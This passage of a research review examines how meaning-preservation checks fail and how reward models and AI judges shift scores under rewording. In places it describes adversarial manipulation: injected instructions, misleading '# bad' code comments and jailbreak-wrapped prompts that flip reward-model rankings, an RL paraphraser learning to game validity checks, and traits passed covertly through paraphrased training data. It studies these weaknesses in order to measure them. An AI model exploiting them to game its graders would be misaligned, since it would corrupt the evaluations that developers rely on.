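| Embedding similarity | The two texts | A number, which must reach a threshold |
| Two-way entailment | The two texts in both orders, often with the question they answer | "Equivalent" if each follows from the other |
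| Language model | The two texts and an instruction | Yes or no, or a score |
| Human rating | The two texts and a statement to agree or disagree with | A rating, averaged over several people |
| Human validation from a list | The two texts and a list of disqualifying changes | Accept or reject, sometimes with a correction |

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The check accepts a rewrite $c$ of a text $q$ if

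$$\cos(e(q), e(c)) \ge \tau,$$

where $e$ is the embedding model and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

This takes little compute and catches rewrites that drift off the subject, but it is much worse at catching small edits that change the claim. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists three kinds of these edits, which change what an adjective applies to, who did what to whom, or what a "not" negates. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same words and subject but make different claims.

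Similarity scores can be high even when a rewrite changes the meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports the same problem with short factual statements. Harmless paraphrases scored above 0.95, but so did some pairs of the form "A is B" and "A is not B", and some pairs with different numbers. Its method keeps the similarity threshold and adds fixed rules to compare negations and numbers.

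Embeddings can represent negation, but a similarity threshold still fails as a check on meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but restate it by replacing many words. In a simple comparison, a reversal moved the embedding less than a faithful restatement in all 180 cases. When the design separated reversal from the amount of shared wording, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. That separation is missing in real rewrites, where paraphrases usually change more words than reversals do.

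Tuning the threshold has limited benefit. *SPARTA* (2025) tuned it on pairs that people had labeled, using a recent embedding model. At the chosen threshold, 0.825, about a third of the accepted pairs were not paraphrases.

### Entailment in both directions

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Requiring entailment in both directions is stricter than Dras's definition of paraphrase, which required only one direction.

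Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this test to measure how unsure a language model is about an answer. A model that answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half is unsure only about wording, so they wanted to count the two as one answer. They first put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement. A small classifier then labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each order. The answers count as equivalent only if both labels are entailment.

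The researchers labeled 300 short answers to factual questions by hand and found that the test was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. A reply of several paragraphs makes many claims, and the classifier would have to detect a change in any of them.

Even a perfect entailment test covers only truth conditions, so a change from "police officer" to "cop" would pass.

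Some researchers use a looser version that rejects a rewrite only if it seems to contradict the original, so it allows additions and omissions. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, combined this version with an embedding threshold of 0.8 and a check that the sentence was acceptable English. They used reinforcement learning to train a paraphrasing model to change a sentiment classifier's output, and gave no reward for rewrites that failed any of these checks.

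The model tried many changes besides paraphrase, such as adding phone numbers, padding sentences with "and and and", and reversing the meaning of a review that said a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". Only some of these changes failed the checks. The researchers had to add rules against very short outputs and against appending words like "nonetheless", which softened a sentence enough to change the classifier's output. A check that is adequate for an ordinary paraphraser may therefore be inadequate for one that benefits from getting past it.

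### Asking a language model

A developer can also give both texts to a language model and ask whether they mean the same thing. The instruction can set a standard of equivalence that suits the task. For example, in *AgentDiff* (2026), the model accepts a reworded question if correct solutions to both versions would give the same answer.

The results of these checks vary a lot. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators read 1,072 pairs of questions and judged whether they "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with an automatic pipeline on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. These were trivia questions and school math problems, where it is fairly clear what counts as a different question.

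*SECA* (2025), which searches for rewordings that make a language model give false answers, got worse results from its checker. The checker accepted every pair that the two human annotators accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%. A flip rate measured on pairs with that much drift in meaning would mean very little.

Developers can make the check stricter by accepting a paraphrase only when the judge is confident that it preserves the meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) did this to select training data for guard models, which screen text for harmful content. When the judge had to be at least 98% confident, 91.67% of the accepted paraphrases were good, but the filter kept only 6.51% of all the good ones. The researchers considered this trade-off worthwhile because a false paraphrase harms training more than a missing one. It is less attractive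 for testing, because the few paraphrases that pass are probably those that changed least, which are the easiest for a scorer to handle.

Tran (2026) used a language model to check the whole catalog of rewrites in *perturber* for preserved meaning. The software offers 68 kinds of rewrite in 11 families, from doubled spaces to free paraphrase. Llama-3.3-70B judged each of 313 pairs of original and rewritten text three times.

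| Rewrites | Example | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Doubled spaces | 1.00 |
| Normalization | Curly quotation marks for straight ones | 1.00 |
| Padding | Blank lines before and after the text | 1.00 |
| Word-level edits | Typos, synonyms, missing apostrophes | 0.74 |
| Mean for all rewrites meant to preserve meaning | | 0.67 |
| Negative control (rewrites that change the content) | Hidden instructions added to the text | 0.15 |

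The gap between 0.67 and 0.15 is good evidence that the judge can distinguish the two groups. But 0.67 isn't a reliable estimate of the share of rewrites that were valid, because the judge seems to have erred in both directions. It judged few of the reordered JSON schemas (machine-readable descriptions of a data format) to have the same meaning as the originals, even though reordering a schema doesn't change which data it accepts. It also accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a sentence beginning "Why did the capital of France".

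Tran also measured how many characters each rewrite changed, to rule out high rates that came only from barely changed text. The judge's rate correlated with this measure at −0.37. Tran calls the two nearly independent, but the correlation suggests that the judge approved heavier edits somewhat less often. The test used six hand-picked inputs and no human labels. It was more useful for debugging, and exposed two faults in the software.

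### Human ratings

A well-known warning about unchecked rewrites comes from research on adversarial attacks, which look for a small change to a text that makes a classifier give the wrong output. By 2019, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that swapped words for supposed synonyms, had high reported success rates. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked whether the swaps had preserved the meaning.

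Morris and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that a rewrite's changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed that the average should be at least 4. Earlier surveys had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, but Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. TextFooler turned one phrase, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its output from positive to negative, which seems correct because the rewrite is negative. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the rewrite than in the original.

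They then tightened TextFooler's constraints. Based on human studies, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and set the minimum between whole texts at 0.98. They also added the grammar checker.

| Reviews | Human rating before | Human rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
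| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

On two further datasets, the attack success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%. Much of the classifiers' apparent fragility therefore came from rewrites that changed the meaning. But such high thresholds also reject valid paraphrases, which must account for some of the fall. The classifiers' real vulnerability to synonym swaps was probably between the original and reduced rates.

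Loose constraints had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's had the slightly higher success rate, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

A set of rewrites with an average rating of 4 can still include some that most people would reject. A rewrite can also preserve the original meaning and still be invalid. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but may change its correct label.

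### Validators with a list of disqualifying changes

A more precise approach is to tell validators which changes disqualify a rewrite. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used sentences with the same meaning in several languages to study how language models work internally. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased 300 English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Serbian and Russian. Every candidate had to reach an embedding similarity of 0.80.

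Native speakers, two per language, then compared each paraphrase with the original in that language. They answered whether it made the same factual claim and whether it read naturally. They had to reject the meaning if the paraphrase

- flipped a negation, or changed the tense in a way that mattered
- changed a number, or changed or left out a name
- changed the modality, such as "may" to "will"
- reversed a comparison, or swapped subject and object
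- otherwise omitted, weakened or added something that altered the claim.

If a paraphrase failed either question, the validator corrected it. The results below include my count of meaning errors from Karne's breakdown.

| Language | Average embedding similarity | Accepted unchanged | Corrected for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.937 | 96.0% | 3.7% |
| Russian | 0.927 | 90.7% | 3.3% |
| Serbian | 0.919 | 70.7% | 24.7% |

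The average similarities differed by less than 0.02, but meaning errors were about seven times as common in Serbian as in the other two languages, so a developer relying on the embedding threshold would have had almost no warning of them.

Validators also disagree. Of the 100 Serbian sentences that both validators read, both flagged 14 and only one flagged another 23, so the failure rate is 14% if a rejection needs two votes and 37% if it needs one. Karne used the one-vote rule.

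A list of differences to ignore works only for the task it was written for. Karne told validators to ignore differences in style and small changes in formality, which makes sense for news and travel writing but would be a mistake for letters of condolence. Annotators can certify rewrites of a rubric in a similar way, using a list written for rubrics.

The validators, both human and automatic, are also worth checking. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) gave each volunteer 100 pairs of sentences per task. Ten were deliberately mismatched to catch inattentive volunteers. Another ten had failed the automatic filter, which helps show whether the filter was rejecting good pairs.

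### Why label-retention figures are hard to compare

Other studies ask people the narrower question of whether the original text's correct label still applies to the rewrite. Three of these studies report very different results.

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, showed 20 people texts that a program had altered by simple rules. Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, changed words in pairs of sentences and asked crowd workers whether the two sentences in each pair still matched in meaning. Roth and colleagues asked whether rewritten financial news kept its sentiment.

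| Study | Rewrites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moradi and Samwald | Typos, repeated words, changed verb forms | 94% kept the meaning |
| Moradi and Samwald | Deleted words, synonyms, negation, reordered words | 39% kept the label |
| Shi and Huang | Word changes in pairs of questions | 79% matched the intended label |
| Shi and Huang | Word changes in pairs of news sentences | 88% matched the intended label |
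| Roth and colleagues | Ordinary paraphrasing model | 100% kept the label |
| Roth and colleagues | Paraphrasing model trained to fool the classifier | 59% kept the label |
| Roth and colleagues | Word-swapping attack | 50% kept the label |

Some of the differences arise because the rewrites were made for different purposes. Moradi and Samwald's 39% is for a set of edits that includes negation, which is meant to change the meaning. Another 12% of the edited texts in that set needed a new label, and the remaining 49% no longer made sense.

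Shi and Huang's workers matched the official label on only 92% of the unmodified question pairs and 95% of the unmodified news pairs. The modifications therefore lowered agreement by about 13 points for question pairs and 7 for news pairs, rather than the 21 and 12 a reader would infer from the table.

The way rewrites are selected also affects how much drift is found. Shi and Huang's sample contained only modified pairs that a classifier had got wrong, and Roth and colleagues examined only rewrites that had changed a classifier's output. Invalid rewrites are overrepresented in such samples for the same reason that they caused 45 of Judge A's 64 flips. The drift among all the rewrites could be much lower.

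Finally, studies use different annotators and instructions. Roth and colleagues used three co-authors as annotators, who did not know which method had produced each rewrite. They had 41 original sentences, and the 100% figure comes from only 18 of them. They say that retention rates vary considerably between papers, partly because some evaluators are harsher than others, and that the important thing is to treat all the methods in one study alike. That is sound advice for comparing attacks, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how much the meaning actually changed.

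### One language model checking another

Because human validation is slow, many developers have one language model write the paraphrases and another check them. *AgentDiff*, for example, uses a larger Qwen2.5 model to check paraphrases written by a smaller one.

The value of a second checking model depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rewrites are invalid and the first checker accepts 20 of them. If the second checker also misses one in five invalid rewrites, but its errors are independent of the first's, it will catch about 16 of the 20. If it misses the same rewrites as the first, it will catch none. The two checkers would then agree on every accepted rewrite, which would look better to the developer than the disagreements that reveal errors.

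A checker that resembles the scorer under test can make the measured flip rate too low. If an AI judge wrongly classifies a rewording as a change in meaning, it may well change its verdict too. Using the same model to check the rewrites removes those cases from the test.

There is some evidence of a similar effect in tests of grammar. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) finds that tests built from pairs of nearly identical sentences become easier for language models when a language model validates the pairs instead of people. One plausible explanation is that the model discards pairs that confuse it, which tend to confuse other models as well.

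Using a checker from a different developer should reduce the overlap in errors, but measuring the remaining overlap requires a sample of human judgments. Some experimenters also rewrite each text twice so that the rewriter's errors partly cancel.

### Paraphrases that pass the check and still transmit a trait

Even a correct check of meaning may not be enough when rewrites serve as training data. Earlier research found that a language model can pick up a preference from another model's unrelated output, such as lists of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this also happens through faithful paraphrases.

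Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. Then they trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction.

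The copy trained on the dolphin lover's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison model. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

Training on a dolphin lover's paraphrases made the model choose dolphins 18.1 points more often even when the original sentences criticized dolphins. Paraphrases of the same sentences by the uninstructed model produced no significant change, so merely mentioning dolphins did not cause the effect.

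Some paraphrases softened or reversed the criticism. "Many ecosystems would benefit more from reallocating dolphin budgets" became a recommendation to redirect funds "towards dolphins", and the first checker accepted it. But a second checker, GPT-5-mini, rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of the accepted paraphrases. Among its rejections in the hostile sets, the researchers found seven such shifts for dolphins and two for eagles, or at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they had sampled. So few shifts seem unlikely to explain the effect. Human validation would strengthen the evidence, since both checkers and the paraphraser come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

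The result fits Sher and McKenzie's point that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions carries information. A pattern of choices across 10,000 paraphrases can apparently reveal something about the model that wrote them, even though any one paraphrase may reveal nothing. A developer who trains a reward model on machine-written paraphrases could therefore pass on a preference of the paraphrasing model that no check of individual texts would find. It is unclear how likely this is, because Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences and used the same model as paraphraser and student. A developer might well use a large model to paraphrase training data for a smaller, unrelated reward model.

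## How far do scores move when only the wording changes?

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They rewrote the pairs in 28 ways and measured how much this accuracy fell. They mostly compared rankings rather than raw scores, because some rewrites can justify a lower score.

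They tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven give each response a score and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The other three are language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that read two responses and pick one.

### Results on reWordBench

Nine of the transformations use fixed templates, for example to add quotation marks or encode the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate the noise in real inputs, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The other nine apply only to code, math or safety questions.

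The table gives the accuracy of two Skywork models before and after nine of the transformations. The 8-billion-parameter model scores responses and the 70-billion-parameter one picks between them.

| Transformation | Skywork 8B | Skywork 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and response | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| "and true is true" or similar, five times | 92% → 85% | 93% → 92% |
| Better response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 95% → 81% |
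| Typos from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Math answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

The math result shows a flaw in RewardBench itself, where every better response in the math section puts the final answer in a box and every worse one puts it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, but it cut the smaller Skywork model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, the largest fall among the ten models. Changes for the others ranged from a slight improvement to a loss of 19 points. The swap also tended to lower the raw scores of the better responses and raise those of the worse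 ones, which suggests that the models had learned to favor boxed answers.

The comments in the code had a larger effect. Eight of the ten models fell below 50% when the labels contradicted the programs' quality, so they apparently gave more weight to the comments than to the code. When both programs carried the same label, most models ranked them about as well as before.

Under 18 of the 28 transformations, the scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place among the seven. The leaders were so close that a model could lose first place without a large drop in accuracy. On the pairs that Wu and colleagues put in quotation marks, three models started at 92% and a fourth at 91%, so a change of a point or two was enough to reorder them.

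A fall in accuracy can also understate how many rankings changed, because new errors and new successes cancel out. For example, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B ranked 85% of pairs correctly before the keyboard typos and 84% after them. It may have changed its ranking on as few as 1% of pairs, or as many as 31% if the 15% it got wrong before and the 16% it got wrong afterwards had no pairs in common. Wu and colleagues also found that some transformations changed raw scores a lot but had little effect on accuracy, and such changes in scores could destabilize training.

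### Which of these transformations keep the meaning?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ten noisy transformations may not preserve meaning exactly. In their examples, speech recognition turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", and deleting a word turned "Common ocean animals" into "Common animals". For these two transformations and for back-translation, they required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, and any similarity threshold is a weak check on meaning.

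The paraphrases came from Llama-3-70B, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. A paraphraser can add an error to the better response or fix the flaw that made the other one worse. Paraphrasing lowered the smaller Skywork model's score by 16 points, while typos lowered it by only 4, even though typos look worse to a reader. Some of that difference may come from such changes, but nobody measured how often they occurred.

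Other transformations raise different doubts. The cipher tests whether a model can decode text, and the explanation supplied with the two-letter cipher wrongly gives the shift as 13 letters. Four transformations put a harmful question inside a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to make a chatbot drop its safety rules. This changes the request considerably, so the view that a refusal should still score higher is based on safety rather than on the meaning staying the same. Labeling a correct program "bad" arguably makes it worse, though a working program should still score higher than a broken one.

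The strongest evidence comes from rewrites whose effect on meaning anyone can check, such as the swapped math formats and the look-alike characters, which a reader can't tell from the originals. Another such rewrite, shortening code by renaming variables and removing spaces, lowered scores by less than 10 points for nine of the ten models and by 18 points for the other.

### Comparing responses in different styles

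A test that rewrites both responses in the same way can miss a reward model's preference for one style over another. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this preference by writing each correct and incorrect response in three styles and comparing each correct version with each incorrect one. The styles are a concise summary, a detailed plain-text answer, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

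In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a response that correctly said the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates superposition, and 4.47 to one that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

Liu and colleagues arrange the nine comparisons in a grid and call a comparison "easy" if the correct response is more elaborate in style, "normal" if the styles match and "hard" if the incorrect response is more elaborate. They tested nearly 40 reward models.

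| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average, 70.1%, but did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Nemotron, which is more than 40 times as large, averaged 69.5%. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best on the hard comparisons.

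These versions differ in content as well as wording. In the chat section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the concise ones must omit a great deal. The test rests on the assumption that correctness matters more than any lost detail, which is safest in math and code. On the hard comparisons, the Skywork model was right only 28.4% of the time in math and 30.7% in code. These figures are from 2024 and probably overstate the present problem, because newer reward models depend less on length.

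### Judges reading reworded responses

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released software that generates similar tests for AI judges, and tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. A language model paraphrased each response, lengthened it, or changed its blank lines, spacing and indentation. The software also submitted identical copies.

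The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected verdict. In the essay task (Persuade), the judges give a score from 1 to 6. In the other two tasks, they mostly answer yes or no, about harmful content in HarmBench and about threats to public safety in FORTRESS.

| Input | Student essays | Harmful content | Public safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
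| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Three layout changes | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Only the harmful-content task clearly supports Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrase does. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score less often for identical copies (first row) than for paraphrases, so the low figures for layout don't show that layout was the cause. On the public-safety task, paraphrase was more disruptive, with paraphrases 26 points below identical copies and layout changes at most 11 points below.

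This confusion comes partly from the measure, which compares a verdict with the expected answer instead of the judge's own earlier verdict. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time therefore also fails. Most tests also used only ten responses, and a judge that gets six of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The software is useful, but this trial can't show which kind of rewrite does more damage.

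### Judges following reworded instructions

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) kept the responses fixed and reworded the judge's instructions. They took published instructions for tasks such as checking a factual answer or rating a summary, and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. Five models then judged material from 12 datasets under all five wordings, giving 825 combinations of model, task, dataset and wording.

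Agreement across the five wordings, measured with kappa, averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by model and task, although the paper's text also gives a figure of 0.24. Judges were most consistent when checking whether an answer was grounded in its source (0.69) and least consistent when rating the overall quality of a reply (0.26).

For comparison, rerunning the judges with identical instructions gave a kappa of 0.89, and ten human annotators working from the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Rewording therefore changed the judges' scores much more than either comparison would suggest.

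The paraphrases did not fully preserve meaning. One set of instructions uses the question "Is the response understandable?", while a variant uses "clear and easy to comprehend", a higher standard. Annotators rated how far pairs of instructions required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. But the human baseline used the same variants, so differences in meaning probably explain only a small part of the judges' disagreement.

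Rewording sometimes changed which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under each of the five wordings. On one dialogue task the ranking never changed. On a test of factual correctness, 43% of rank positions changed between wordings, and three of the four reworded prompts changed the top-ranked model. The factual task was the worst affected, which is odd because judges agreed more on individual verdicts there. One possible explanation is that the four models were nearly tied.

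No wording was consistently best. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the original instructions and the best-performing variant differed by at most 0.02 in their correlation with those ratings. Keeping only the cases where more than half of the wordings produced the same score gave a higher correlation than simply averaging the scores across wordings. On one dataset, it rose from 0.54 to 0.63. Part of this gain must come from discarding the disputed cases, which are likely to be the hardest. When the researchers restored those cases using their average scores, the correlation was 0.61 on that dataset and lower than with simple averaging on another.

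### Scorers of reasoning steps and robot behavior

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on PRM-BiasBench, a set of math solutions with eight kinds of rewrite, four that preserve meaning and four that damage it. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for some of the rewrites in each group.

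| Rewrite | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Reordered text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |

These scorers barely responded to wording, but the Skywork model also deducted only 0.15 for an invented assumption. Barely responding to paraphrase is less impressive when a scorer also responds weakly to errors.

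The validation method may have made both models' scores look more stable than they are. GPT-4o checked every rewrite, but people reviewed only the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5, and removed those with problems. Faulty rewrites were therefore more likely to be removed if they changed the score by a large amount than by a small one.

*EST-PRM* (2026) reports that process reward models are highly sensitive to changes in the structure of a solution. One of its transformations inserts redundant steps that restate or verify earlier work without affecting the final answer. This is compatible with the PRM-BiasBench result, because the harmless rewrites in PRM-BiasBench change the words inside a step, while EST-PRM changes the sequence of steps. Neither result shows that these scorers are robust or fragile in general.

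In robotics, developers use models that process both images and text to judge how far a robot has got with a task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,390 recordings of real robots, labelled with their true progress, with 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. Rewording an instruction could change a model's verdict on the same recording from failure to success. The models' judgments became less stable as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording. Reward models trained specifically on robot recordings were much steadier than general-purpose models.

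The robot's behavior is identical in both cases, so a change in score can't result from damage to what is being scored, as it can in tests that reword the scored text. A faulty paraphrase of the instruction could still justify a different score, which is why the verification matters.

### The newest and largest models

Larger models do somewhat better on some rewrites. On reWordBench, the 70-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 10 points when the text was paraphrased and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 16, but the two did equally badly when characters were replaced with look-alikes. Jeung and colleagues found that neither greater size nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the problem.

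Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models are also sensitive to wording, based on a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on 400 examples. The two models agreed closely on objective tasks (a kappa of 0.82) and poorly on summaries (0.25). But agreement between two models doesn't measure how much either one's verdicts depend on wording.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that even without rewording, frontier judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts when they received the same input again or the same input with a random string added. It is unclear how far results for older judges such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply to the strongest current models.

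### Subtracting jitter

The excess flip rate is the flip rate under a rewrite minus the flip rate that jitter alone would produce. Suppose a judge passes or fails 500 responses. It reads each original twice and each paraphrase twice, with these invented results:

| Comparison | Changed verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, first and second run | 30 | 6% |
| Paraphrase, first and second run | 40 | 8% |
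| Original and paraphrase | 65 | 13% |

The average jitter is 7%, so the excess flip rate is 6 percentage points. If human reviewers find that 3% of the paraphrases changed the correct verdict, up to 3 of those 6 points may come from the judge correctly changing its verdict.

The reason for rerunning the paraphrases as well as the originals becomes clear from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge passes a particular response and $q$ the probability that it passes the paraphrase. If the runs are independent, two runs on the original differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs on the paraphrase differ with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run on each differs with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

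$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

The excess flip rate is the average of $(p-q)^2$, the squared change in the probability of a pass when the text is paraphrased. It is zero when paraphrasing doesn't change that probability, even if the judge is erratic. If a developer reruns only the originals, a paraphrase that makes the judge less certain adds jitter that looks like an effect of wording, and the result no longer equals that average.

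Because of the squaring, small, consistent shifts also barely affect the measure. Suppose every response has a 60% chance of passing before a rewrite and a 40% chance after it. The flip rate is 52% and the jitter is 48%, so the excess is only 4 points, although the pass rate has fallen by 20 points. A test should therefore also report the change in the average verdict.

Setting a judge's temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) close to zero doesn't remove variation between identical runs. When Subasic and colleagues did this in their main experiments, five identical runs gave the same verdict only 89.8% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between identical runs fell to a kappa of 0.39, about the same as the agreement between different wordings at the lower temperature. Someone who tested reworded instructions at 0.7 without a baseline of identical runs could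 easily blame the wording for what was mostly random variation.

A few identical reruns per item may be enough to estimate jitter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which studies judges that apply written safety policies, compared three reruns with six. The jitter estimate changed by at most 0.4 percentage points and the excess flip rate by at most 0.8.

### When the program that reads the answer is at fault

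Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the software that extracts an answer from a model's output. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven language models questions from six standard tests, each with 12 differently worded instructions. They marked the answers both with the usual automatic methods and with an AI judge that checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

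On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. With this method, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the AI judge marked the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of the four models that both methods could mark also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

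On math problems, a careful automatic method did just as well. The standard software recognizes that two expressions are equal even if they look different, and the corresponding correlations were 0.96 with either method. Rigid matching therefore caused the problem, rather than automatic marking in general.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact. This holds for average scores on their tests, but individual answers varied more. When people marked a sample of answers, the answers to all 12 instructions received the same mark on 73% of questions overall, and on only 52% in a graduate-level science test. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others and leave the average unchanged, as they do in reWordBench's accuracy figures.

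The same fault can affect tests of AI judges. If a reworded instruction leads a judge to write "The reply is clear" instead of "Yes", a program that looks for "Yes" may record a changed verdict when the verdict is the same. Reading a sample of the outputs recorded as changed would reveal this.

### Consistency over several paraphrases

Some studies count an item as consistent only if a model gets every version of it right. The share of consistent items falls quickly as accuracy drops, even if wording has no special effect. If a model answers each of $k$ versions correctly with independent probability $p$, it gets all of them right with probability $p^k$. With six versions, a model with 96.4% accuracy would be consistent on about 80% of items, and one with 86% accuracy on about 40%.

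*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested nine models on judging mathematical statements true or false, using 50 theorems with several paraphrases each. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got every version right for 82% of the theorems, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for 50%.

The later version of *FormInv* attributes most of this 32-point gap to the models' accuracy, correcting the first version, which presented the gap as something standard tests had missed. Thomas and Thomas randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the items, which preserves accuracy but removes any link between versions of the same theorem. The shuffled data gave a gap of 40.3 points. The models were about 9 points more consistent than the shuffled data because their errors clustered on particular theorems.

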